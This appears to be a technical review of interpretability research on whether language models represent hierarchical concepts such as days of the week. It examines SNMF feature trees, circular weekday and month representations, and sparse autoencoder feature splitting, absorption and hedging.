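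The separate neurons' effects on other days seem to reflect the order of the week slightly more than the split between weekdays and weekend. Both exceptions involve neighbouring days. On average, a day's own neurons lower its two neighbours by 1.2 and the other four days by 1.8, and the neighbours are lowered less in six of the seven rows. The neurons for Monday to Friday lower the other weekdays and the weekend by almost the same amount, 1.9 and 2.0. This isn't evidence against a weekend category, because these neurons exclude any that Saturday and Sunday share. The smaller effect on neighbours suggests that the neurons that distinguish the days retain some information about order, but seven rows from a single prompt can't settle the question.

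The experiment also lacks a comparison with random neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) points out that overlap alone doesn't show that shared neurons are responsible for a computation. It tests the neurons shared by arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code by removing them, then by keeping only them, and compares both results with those for random sets of the same size. In *H-Probes* (2026), removing a subspace that encodes distances in a tree lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems by 5.49 points. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 2.75 points, so without this control the effect would have looked twice as large.

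A random set of neurons is unlikely to reproduce the specific pattern in the seven separate rows, but it could well produce a general rise or fall like the one in the last row. It would also help to test whether GPT-2 can still complete a sentence such as "The day after Monday is" with the shared neurons removed, because amplification shows how those neurons can affect the output but not whether the model can produce the name of a day without them.

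Shafran and colleagues also built the tree from GPT-2 Small but intervened on GPT-2 Large, and the neurons of one have no direct counterparts in the other. They must therefore have identified the shared neurons again in GPT-2 Large, for which they show no tree. The results suggest that both models reuse neurons across the days, but they don't show that the neurons behind the tree in GPT-2 Small have the effects in the table.

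### Parents and children beyond the calendar

To check whether the pattern extends beyond weekdays, Shafran and colleagues built a second set of 873 sentences. They got 50 nouns, such as "car", from GPT-4o and related concepts, such as "tire", from ConceptNet. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash write five sentences for each related concept.

For this test, the paper lists four ConceptNet relations, "has a", "part of", "substance of" and "member of". These connect a whole with its parts, materials or members, rather than a category with its kinds. Another description of a set of 873 sentences also mentions a "type of" relation, so the data may include some kinds. Even so, the test mostly concerns whether the features for a car's parts merge into one feature, and that feature could simply represent cars as a topic.

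They factorised the activations with 500 narrow features and then with 200 broad ones, and kept only the broad features (parents) that had at least two narrow features as children. This left 93 parents in Llama 3.1 8B and 67 in Gemma 2 2B, so the test excluded more than half of the broad features in each model.

Next, they amplified each parent and each child separately on 20 prompts and ranked the tokens by how much their logits rose. They took the ten highest-ranked tokens for every child and calculated the fraction that were also in the parent's top 50, which they call coverage. If a parent has two children whose lists don't overlap, a coverage of 0.45 means that nine of the children's 20 tokens are also in the parent's top 50.

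| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Random, Llama | Gemma 2 2B | Random, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Mean coverage per child | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Diversity of the children | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Coverage varies considerably between parents, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. Diversity is 1 minus the overlap between the children's lists, so a value of 0.99 means the lists share almost no tokens.

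Shafran and colleagues describe the random baseline in two ways, either as replacing the true parent with an unrelated feature or as keeping the parent and replacing its children with randomly chosen narrow features. Both versions compare a parent with features it was not built from.

### Would an arbitrary group of features pass?

Shafran and colleagues conclude from these results that the hierarchies are properties of the activation space, "not artifacts of the SNMF decomposition". The results don't justify this conclusion, because the way the algorithm computes a parent already makes that parent likely to promote its children's tokens.

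The regression step makes each broad feature a weighted sum of the narrow ones. Ignoring the later trimming and fine-tuning, a parent p with children c₁, c₂ and so on has the form

p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + smaller contributions from other features

To turn a feature into the direction it writes into the residual stream, we multiply it by the MLP layer's output matrix W. This step preserves sums:

Wp = w₁Wc₁ + w₂Wc₂ + …

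The parent therefore adds a mixture of its children's directions. Later layers can change the effect on the logits, but the effects of small pushes will still roughly add up.

Suppose five narrow features represent tyres, Tuesday, violins, soup and the past tense. Each raises the logits of ten tokens by 5 and leaves all others unchanged, and no two features raise the same token. If we treat the average of the five as their parent, it raises all fifty tokens by 1 and changes nothing else. Its top 50 tokens are exactly the ones its children raise, so coverage is 1. Diversity is also 1, and coverage is the same for every child. Against random features, its coverage would be close to 0. This made-up parent does better than the real ones on every measure, although it doesn't correspond to any concept.

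Real parents score lower partly because they also contain other features and because trimming removes some of their neurons, so their scores of 0.46 and 0.37 are not evidence that the features are unrelated. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary mixture would score under the same conditions.

High diversity doesn't resolve this either, because the random baseline shows that unrelated features also have separate lists. Shafran and colleagues take high diversity as evidence that the children specialise, and they may be right. If one list consists of different spellings and forms of "Monday" and another of those of "Tuesday", the lists can have no overlap even though both features contain a strong "day" component.

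A stricter baseline, which would need no new sentences, would use parents made from arbitrary groups of features. For every real parent, a researcher could pick the same number of unrelated narrow features, combine them with the same weights, trim the result in the same way and measure its coverage of those features. Real parents might still score higher, because when several children use the same neuron with the same sign, their weights on it add up and the neuron is more likely to survive trimming. The difference between real and arbitrary parents would show how much the shared neurons contribute.

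Researchers could also build the parent feature from only some of its children. If a feature built only from the features for Monday to Thursday also promotes Friday, Saturday and Sunday, it must contain something common to days, because the features for those three days contributed nothing to it. Testing the parent only on the children used to build it can't show this.

The same objection is weaker against the weekday intervention, because it amplifies neurons shared by all seven day features, whereas a sum can also include neurons that only one feature uses. Seven arbitrary features would probably have no neuron in common, so there would be nothing to amplify. But Shafran and colleagues selected the neurons using the same seven days on which they measured the effect. A cleaner test would select the neurons shared by six days and check whether amplifying them has the same effect on the seventh.

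The five additional trees contribute little to the argument. They come from the second set of sentences, and Shafran and colleagues chose them by hand from a larger pool to illustrate different kinds of merging. Two combine features related to dining and to music, but another combines features with different meanings and similar syntax, so a merge doesn't always correspond to a broader concept. All five come from layer 0, the first layer, where each token has passed through only one attention step and its activation still depends largely on the token itself.

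### How well the individual features work

The rest of Shafran and colleagues' evidence concerns individual features instead of trees. They fitted SNMF to 200 generated sentences on 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that matched the description and five that didn't. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. SNMF did about as well as large published SAEs and better than small SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same sentences.

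The steering test used the prompt "I think that" and generated 112 continuations per feature, eight at each of seven strengths in both directions. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and only the best result for each feature counted. SNMF did better than the SAEs at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

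The comparison was somewhat uneven. The 100 SNMF features came from text GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate specific concepts, while the 100 latents from each published SAE were a random sample from a much larger dictionary. The small SAEs were trained on the same data as SNMF, but Shafran and colleagues report that training on so little text was unstable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering after all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, SNMF is competitive with SAEs on small evaluations, but there are still few systematic large-scale comparisons.

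Good steering results make it more plausible that the features at the lowest level of a tree affect the model's output. They don't show that features at higher levels do, because Shafran and colleagues ran this comparison on features from a single factorisation.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Shafran and colleagues published their work at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the weekday tree or of the GPT-2 Large intervention. Other researchers have used the factorisation for different purposes. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses it to find and erase the features of a concept in each MLP layer separately. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a method for separating the concepts that a single neuron responds to, fits semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation to 400,000 tokens as a baseline. This shows that the basic method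 can run on far more text than 200 sentences, although the setup differs and has only one level of features.

In *From Directions to Regions*, the closest follow-up, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) treat broad concepts differently. They divide the residual stream's activation space into regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which activations vary. They trained the method on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions contain mostly one word, such as "National", while others cover a theme such as films. Several neighbouring regions may together cover a broader concept such as emotions.

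In this account, the broad concept "emotions" is a neighbourhood, so individual emotions need not contain a common parent vector. The level of detail also depends on the model and the number of regions. As the number grew, most regions in Gemma 2 2B became narrow, but most in Llama 3.1 8B were still broad at 32,000. The same approach could be applied to weekdays in ordinary text. Finding seven neighbouring regions would suggest that the days form a related group, but a further test would be needed to show that they share a "day" component.

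## Weekdays and months as points on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some language models represent days and months as points on circles, in calendar order. They also showed that moving a day to another point on the circle changes the model's answers to date questions. A model can have both such a circle and a shared "day" component, but the circle can also account for some of the groups in a tree of days.

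### Features that need two dimensions

Instead of treating every feature as a single direction, Engels and colleagues allow a feature to assign several numbers to each input on which it is active. They then ask whether a two-dimensional feature is really two simpler features side by side. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

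- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
- Mixture: the inputs fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is always zero on one of them. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction, because a poodle would leave the direction for beagles at zero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. When weekdays lie on a circle, neither coordinate represents a day by itself. If each child concept instead has its own direction, the children form a mixture and each can count as a separate feature.

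Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the least information that a gives about b across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Seven exact points on a circle are a borderline case for the mixture index, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the data, or 29%, if all days are equally common. Engels and colleagues point out that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index, so it matters whether any points lie between the days.

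### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They argue that an SAE, which activates only a few latents at a time, needs many latents to reconstruct a circle, and that neighbouring latents will point in similar directions. They then plotted the reconstruction from each group's latents alone.

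In GPT-2 Small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three formed circles, for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found circles for the days and months. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, counting mirror images as the same, and twelve months in almost 20 million, so calendar order is unlikely to be an accident.

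The GPT-2 groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by irreducibility score. Combining the scores another way put the months 105th. Engels and colleagues found no other clear examples in Mistral, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

Their grouping method could easily miss some circles. In Mistral, it ignored cosine similarities below 0.5. It would therefore group seven latents spaced evenly round a circle, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, but not five, where neighbours have a similarity of only 0.31. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that cosine similarity failed to group the latents for days, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, while statistics on which latents fire together succeeded, but it tested only three latents for each concept.

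The circles appear in the second and third principal components, the directions of second- and third-largest variation. The first component mainly reflects how strongly the latents fire, and the circle widens as they fire more strongly. Engels and colleagues therefore describe the whole shape as a cone. All the days share the direction of the cone's axis, so this direction could represent the parent concept "day".

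Mistral's circle of days also has a position for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and its circle of months has "winter" between December and January. In a tree, "weekend" would be above the two days instead of between them. But the average of Saturday and Sunday also lies halfway between them, at 90% of the circle's radius, so a parent formed by averaging would be close to the point on the circle between the two days. "Weekday" would be a better test, because the average of Monday to Friday lies well inside the circle, in Wednesday's direction at 36% of the radius.

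### Using the circle for date arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They combined each of the 7 days with durations of one to seven days, and each of the 12 months with durations of one to twelve months. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the possible answers.

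| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can represent the order of the days without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models, Mistral and Llama, make different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about days, 13 are exactly one day too early, as would happen with a small error in position along the week. Llama's 20 wrong answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, whatever the correct answer.

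The main experiment changes the day's position on the circle. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", it works as follows:

1. Reduce the activation at "Monday" to its five largest principal components.
2. Train a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle, (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), where j runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.
3. Replace Monday's position with that of another day, such as Friday, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts.

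If the model uses the circle to compute its answer, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues ran 294 such replacements for days and 1,584 for months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect fell around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token. They also tested positions inside and outside the circle in one layer of Mistral and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

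A probe fitted to seven days with five components has a lot of freedom to find a circle, so it matters that the plane from the SAE clustering also works. Engels and colleagues found this plane without telling the algorithm which latents concerned days. At layer 8 of Mistral, using this plane raised the new answer's logit above the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. When they applied both at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the trained probe had almost no effect.

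These experiments are good evidence that the circle determines which day the model uses. They don't test the parent concept, because the average that replaces the rest of the activation still contains whatever all seven days share.

### Seven positions and a separate adding mechanism

Later work has confirmed the circles but changed the account of how models use them. Engels and colleagues suggested that a model might calculate dates by something like rotation, because they also found a circle for the answer in late layers of Mistral. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B, which, with different prompts, answered 92% of the weekday questions and 82% of the month questions correctly. The day or month in the question lies on a circle, but the circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined the day or month with the duration at layer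 18.

In between, the model adds ordinary numbers. For "six months after August", it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. The researchers checked this by transferring part of the activation between prompts. Transferring it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and transferring it the other way made it answer "14". Neither transfer worked every time, but the months-to-numbers transfer gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model therefore seems to use the circle to identify the starting month and help express the answer, but not to do the addition. This result covers only one model, and Mistral may work differently.

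Evidence from two papers suggests that the gaps between the days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supports a continuous reading, because distances along fitted curves match distances between the resulting output probabilities.

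*Spokes, not a Ring* found the calendar order again in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but its main results, from Llama, suggest that the days occupy seven separate positions. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moves a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", move it about as far. When the researchers moved a day's representation halfway towards its neighbour and asked for the hour of a train, the predicted hour changed by about one minute at most. A push of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

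In ordinary web text, the points for each day are spread widely, mostly because contexts shift all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted these shifts, seven distinct clusters remained. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, its activation usually stays in the direction of one of them and moves towards the centre, so these sentences don't fill the gaps between clusters.

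Moving a representation along the circle at an early layer also changes the output in steps. The output changes little near each day and rapidly between days. It changes more smoothly when the representation is moved at a layer close to the output, which may explain the earlier evidence for continuity. The logits for day names account for part of the steps, and the researchers warn that concepts with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently. For days, though, seven separate states in circular order fit a tree more easily than a continuous circle does, because each state could be a child of "day".

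### How a circle turns into a tree

A circle and a parent component can fit into one formula:

day j = d + r(cos(2πj/7)u₁ + sin(2πj/7)u₂)

Here d is the component that all days share, r is the circle's radius, and u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to d. The seven positions on the circle sum to zero, so the average of the seven days is exactly d. A model could therefore use d to represent "day" and the position on the circle to represent which day. This is a two-level tree, and the formula adds no level between "day" and the individual days.

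Hierarchical clustering will still add levels to days arranged on a circle. Without the shared component d, days one, two and three steps apart have cosines of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. If d is as long as the circle's radius, including it raises these to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. All the cosines are then positive, but neighbouring days are still the most similar. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar relation for features in general, in which cosine similarity falls as nearby values move apart.

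Suppose a clustering algorithm compares two groups by the average cosine between their members, and a little noise breaks the ties. Using the cosines without the shared component, it could proceed as follows:

1. It merges neighbouring days at 0.62 until there are three pairs and one day left over, for example Monday–Tuesday, Wednesday–Thursday, Saturday–Sunday and Friday.
2. It adds the remaining day to a neighbouring pair at an average of 0.20, for example making Wednesday–Friday.
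3. It merges the two remaining pairs at −0.18, giving Saturday–Tuesday.
4. It joins the last two groups at −0.42.

A researcher could label a cluster of Wednesday to Friday "end of the working week". Different noise could group Tuesday to Thursday instead, which would look like "middle of the week". If the days are evenly spaced apart from random noise, Saturday and Sunday form a pair in three out of seven trees on average. Real circles have uneven gaps, so the same tree may appear every time, but its stability would not be evidence of categories.

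However, when the days are evenly spaced on a circle, this procedure never separates Monday to Friday from the weekend at the top. The top fork always puts four consecutive days on one side and three on the other. We can add a shared component to Monday to Friday and another of the same length to Saturday and Sunday, perpendicular to the first and to everything else. The top fork separates weekdays from the weekend once these components are longer than about half the circle's radius. Shorter components may not change the top fork, so the representations can still distinguish weekdays from the weekend even if the tree doesn't show that split.

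Recursive factorisation can also turn a circle into groups. If the circle is centred on zero, three parents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct all seven days exactly with non-negative amounts. If one parent points at Wednesday, it contributes slightly more to Tuesday and Thursday than to Wednesday, and about a third as much to Monday and Friday, so it looks like "middle of the week". The next parent contributes most to Friday and Saturday and looks like "end of the week". Rotating all three parents together by any angle gives an equally exact reconstruction with different groups.

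A plain circle would therefore produce the "middle of the week" and "end of the week" groups in Shafran and colleagues' GPT-2 tree, but not the extra neurons that Saturday and Sunday share.

### Several latents on one circle

SAEs can create a similar appearance of levels. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of latents on points from a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, and each fired only on its own arc. With more latents, the arcs became narrower and the total training loss (reconstruction error plus a penalty for using latents) fell slightly.

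In a simplified case, only one latent fires for each point on a circle of radius 1. If that latent's direction is an angle θ away from the point, the smallest possible squared reconstruction error is sin²θ. The average error is 18% of the squared radius with four evenly spaced latents, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. The SAE can therefore keep reducing its error by using more latents to divide the same circle more finely, even though there are no new concepts to find.

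Suppose the circle represents the time of year. A small SAE might have a latent that fires from December to February, and a larger one might have a latent for each of those months. The three latents would look like children of a parent, "winter", even though the small SAE could have covered the circle equally well with a latent for November to January. Its latents divide up a continuous variable, and the borders between them need not correspond to any category.

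Training the small SAE several times from different starting points could help show whether "winter" is a real category. If it is, its borders should recur across runs, but if the months form an even circle, the borders may move. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that circles and similar shapes may help explain why SAEs often learn different latents on different runs. The argument applies less to individual days if they are separate states, because the borders between them are then fixed, but it still applies to any latent that groups several days.

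Bhalla and colleagues found latents in Llama 3.1 8B that respond selectively to individual days. Most of their SAEs also had some latents that fire on years with the same last digit and others that carry information about the decade. These two kinds of latent form overlapping classifications instead of a tree. A latent for the 1980s could be a parent of a latent for 1987, but a latent for years ending in 7 can't be a child of the 1980s latent, because it also fires on 1967 and 1977.

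Michaud and colleagues also found that when points varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs gained little beyond about four latents for a circle, probably two opposite directions for each of its two dimensions. Points on the weekday circle vary in this way too, but it is unclear whether SAEs trained on real models also soon stop gaining from more latents. Even four latents could suggest a category that isn't there. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, a latent pointing halfway between Saturday and Sunday would fire at 0.90 on those two days, at 0.22 on Friday and Monday, and not at all on the other three. A researcher who looked at its strongest examples would probably label it "weekend".

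## What happens when a sparse autoencoder is enlarged or factorised again

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Training a second SAE on the latents of the first can break narrow latents into more general parts. Both results are weaker evidence of nested concepts than they appear, because SAE training favours solutions in which few latents fire. This preference alone can merge a parent concept into its child or fuse two independent concepts into one latent.

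### The training objective

For an activation x, an SAE first computes its latents f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one latent's encoder direction, and each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero, so a latent fires only when x lies far enough along its encoder direction. The direction that makes a latent fire can differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

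Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, where λ controls how strongly the loss penalises active latents. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise halving all the latents and doubling the decoder directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents, which also favours solutions that need few of them.

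### Feature splitting

Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in a one-layer transformer in 2023. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". But the latents in the 2023 report did not form a strict tree, because some merged as the SAE grew.

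Larger SAEs also capture features that smaller ones miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. It counts a latent in a larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

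Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this using an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". The larger SAE is sparser but represents no new concept, and "blue square" could count as a child of either "blue" or "square".

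### Why a child latent absorbs its parent

Absorption occurs when a parent latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept because a child latent's direction already includes the parent's. The training loss leads to absorption if the child concept never occurs without its parent. Let p be the parent's direction and c the direction that distinguishes the child, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is p when only the parent is present and p + c when the child is present too.

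If each direction has its own latent, both latents fire at 1 on the child, for a total activation of 2. The SAE can lower this total by pointing the child latent's decoder along p + c. This vector has length √2, so the child latent can reconstruct it alone by firing at about 1.41. The parent latent must then stay off on the child. An encoder direction of p − c keeps it off, because the dot product of p − c is 1 with p and 0 with p + c.

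| Latents | Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Parent only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | Child | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | Parent only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Child | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. Absorption saves 0.59λ each time the child occurs.

Suppose "Monday" is a "weekday" direction plus a refinement. A single "Monday" latent that absorbs "weekday" has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents, so the "weekday" latent stops firing on Monday and its examples include only Tuesday to Friday. If the SAE has a latent for each of the five days, all of them can absorb "weekday", and the parent latent may fire only on words such as "weekday" itself. The reduction in penalty is larger for deeper hierarchies. If Monday also contains a "day" direction, the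 penalty is 3 for three separate latents and √3 (about 1.73) for a single one.

An SAE can also reach this solution gradually, because every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the child latent takes over an increasing share δ of the parent direction. Their proof allows decoder directions of any length, so the total activation falls from 2 to 1. If the child's decoder direction must have length 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

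Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent, even though it had a latent for each feature.

Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied. The child latent always added a similar amount of the parent direction, and the parent latent fired weakly to correct the difference, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. Partial absorption also occurred when the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

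The argument requires only that one feature always accompanies another. The word "Monday" always names a weekday, and in standard spelling it also always starts with a capital letter. A "Monday" latent could therefore absorb a "capital letter" direction in the same way as a "weekday" direction, even though Monday is not a kind of capital letter.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" starting with T, and asked for the first letter of another word. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream at that word and compared them with the latents of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google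 DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

Many SAEs had a latent that seemed to represent a particular first letter, but none identified the letters as well as the probes. In layer 3, for example, one latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. This score combines the share of S-words the latent fires on with how often it is right when it fires. The latent did not fire on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter and the probe could detect it.

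A latent that responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", fired instead of the main S-latent. Its cosine similarity with the S-probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S-latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the logit of S relative to the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This shows that the model used the parent direction inside the latent to name the letter.

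They measured how often this happens in the following steps:

1. Find the latent or group of latents that best identifies a letter. Upper-case and lower-case L, for instance, sometimes have separate latents, which is ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the words for which all these latents stay off but the probe gives the correct letter.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
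4. Count a word as a case of absorption if one latent has a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words for which the probe correctly identifies the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers.

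These rates probably underestimate the problem. The measure misses cases where several latents share the parent direction or where the parent latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

Absorption also affects attempts to control a model by editing its latents. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. A failed edit of a parent latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the parent concept, since the concept may have reached the output through another latent.

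### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A smaller SAE doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the opposite error, where an SAE with too few latents mixes part of a missing concept into the latent for a related one. This happens because SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error, and reconstructing two concepts imperfectly can give a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

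Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the parent direction p and the child direction c. The input is p with probability a and p + c with probability b. If the latent points at an angle α away from p towards c, and we ignore the offsets, the average squared length it can capture is

a cos²α + b(1 + sin 2α)

This is largest when tan 2α = 2b/a, so the best angle is above zero whenever the child occurs. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, it is about 13 degrees, and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child direction as of the parent direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found a ratio of about a quarter when they trained an SAE on artificial data with these probabilities. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child appears only when the parent latent is firing anyway.

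| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Reconstruction error |
| Available latents | One for each concept | Too few |
| Parent latent | Stays off for some children | Contains part of its children |
| Relation required | Child always occurs with parent | Any correlation |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |

Hedging can also affect concepts that aren't nested, because correlation is enough to cause it. If two concepts rarely occur together, the latent for one can contain a negative amount of the other. For instance, no token is both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so if an SAE has a latent for Monday but none for Tuesday, the Monday latent could point slightly away from Tuesday.

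To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents. If the original latents contained parts of concepts that had no latent of their own, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those concepts. The researchers therefore measured how much the original latents' decoder directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference expected for random directions.

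In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute these links use. This broader latent had apparently contained part of the narrower concept.

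The broad latents in a small SAE contain parts of their child features (hedging), and the narrow latents in a large SAE may contain their parent features (absorption). Both effects influence comparisons between small and large SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small groups of latents to reconstruct the input without the rest, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### Breaking latents apart with a second SAE

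To test whether the latents of a large SAE have simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions. The meta-SAE takes each decoder direction as input, in place of an activation, and reconstructs it from a small dictionary of meta-latents. Recursive SNMF similarly uses its own features as input to another factorisation.

The first SAE had 49,152 latents for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used four of them per latent on average. These are some of its decompositions:

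- "Albert Einstein": scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.
- "Rugby": sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.
- "Android", the operating system: mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Some of these parts are broader categories, such as scientist for Einstein and operating system for Android. Others are associations, such as Ireland for rugby, or facts about spelling. The meta-latents for rugby don't form levels. A meta-SAE therefore produces overlapping attributes, some of which can serve as parent concepts in a hierarchy.

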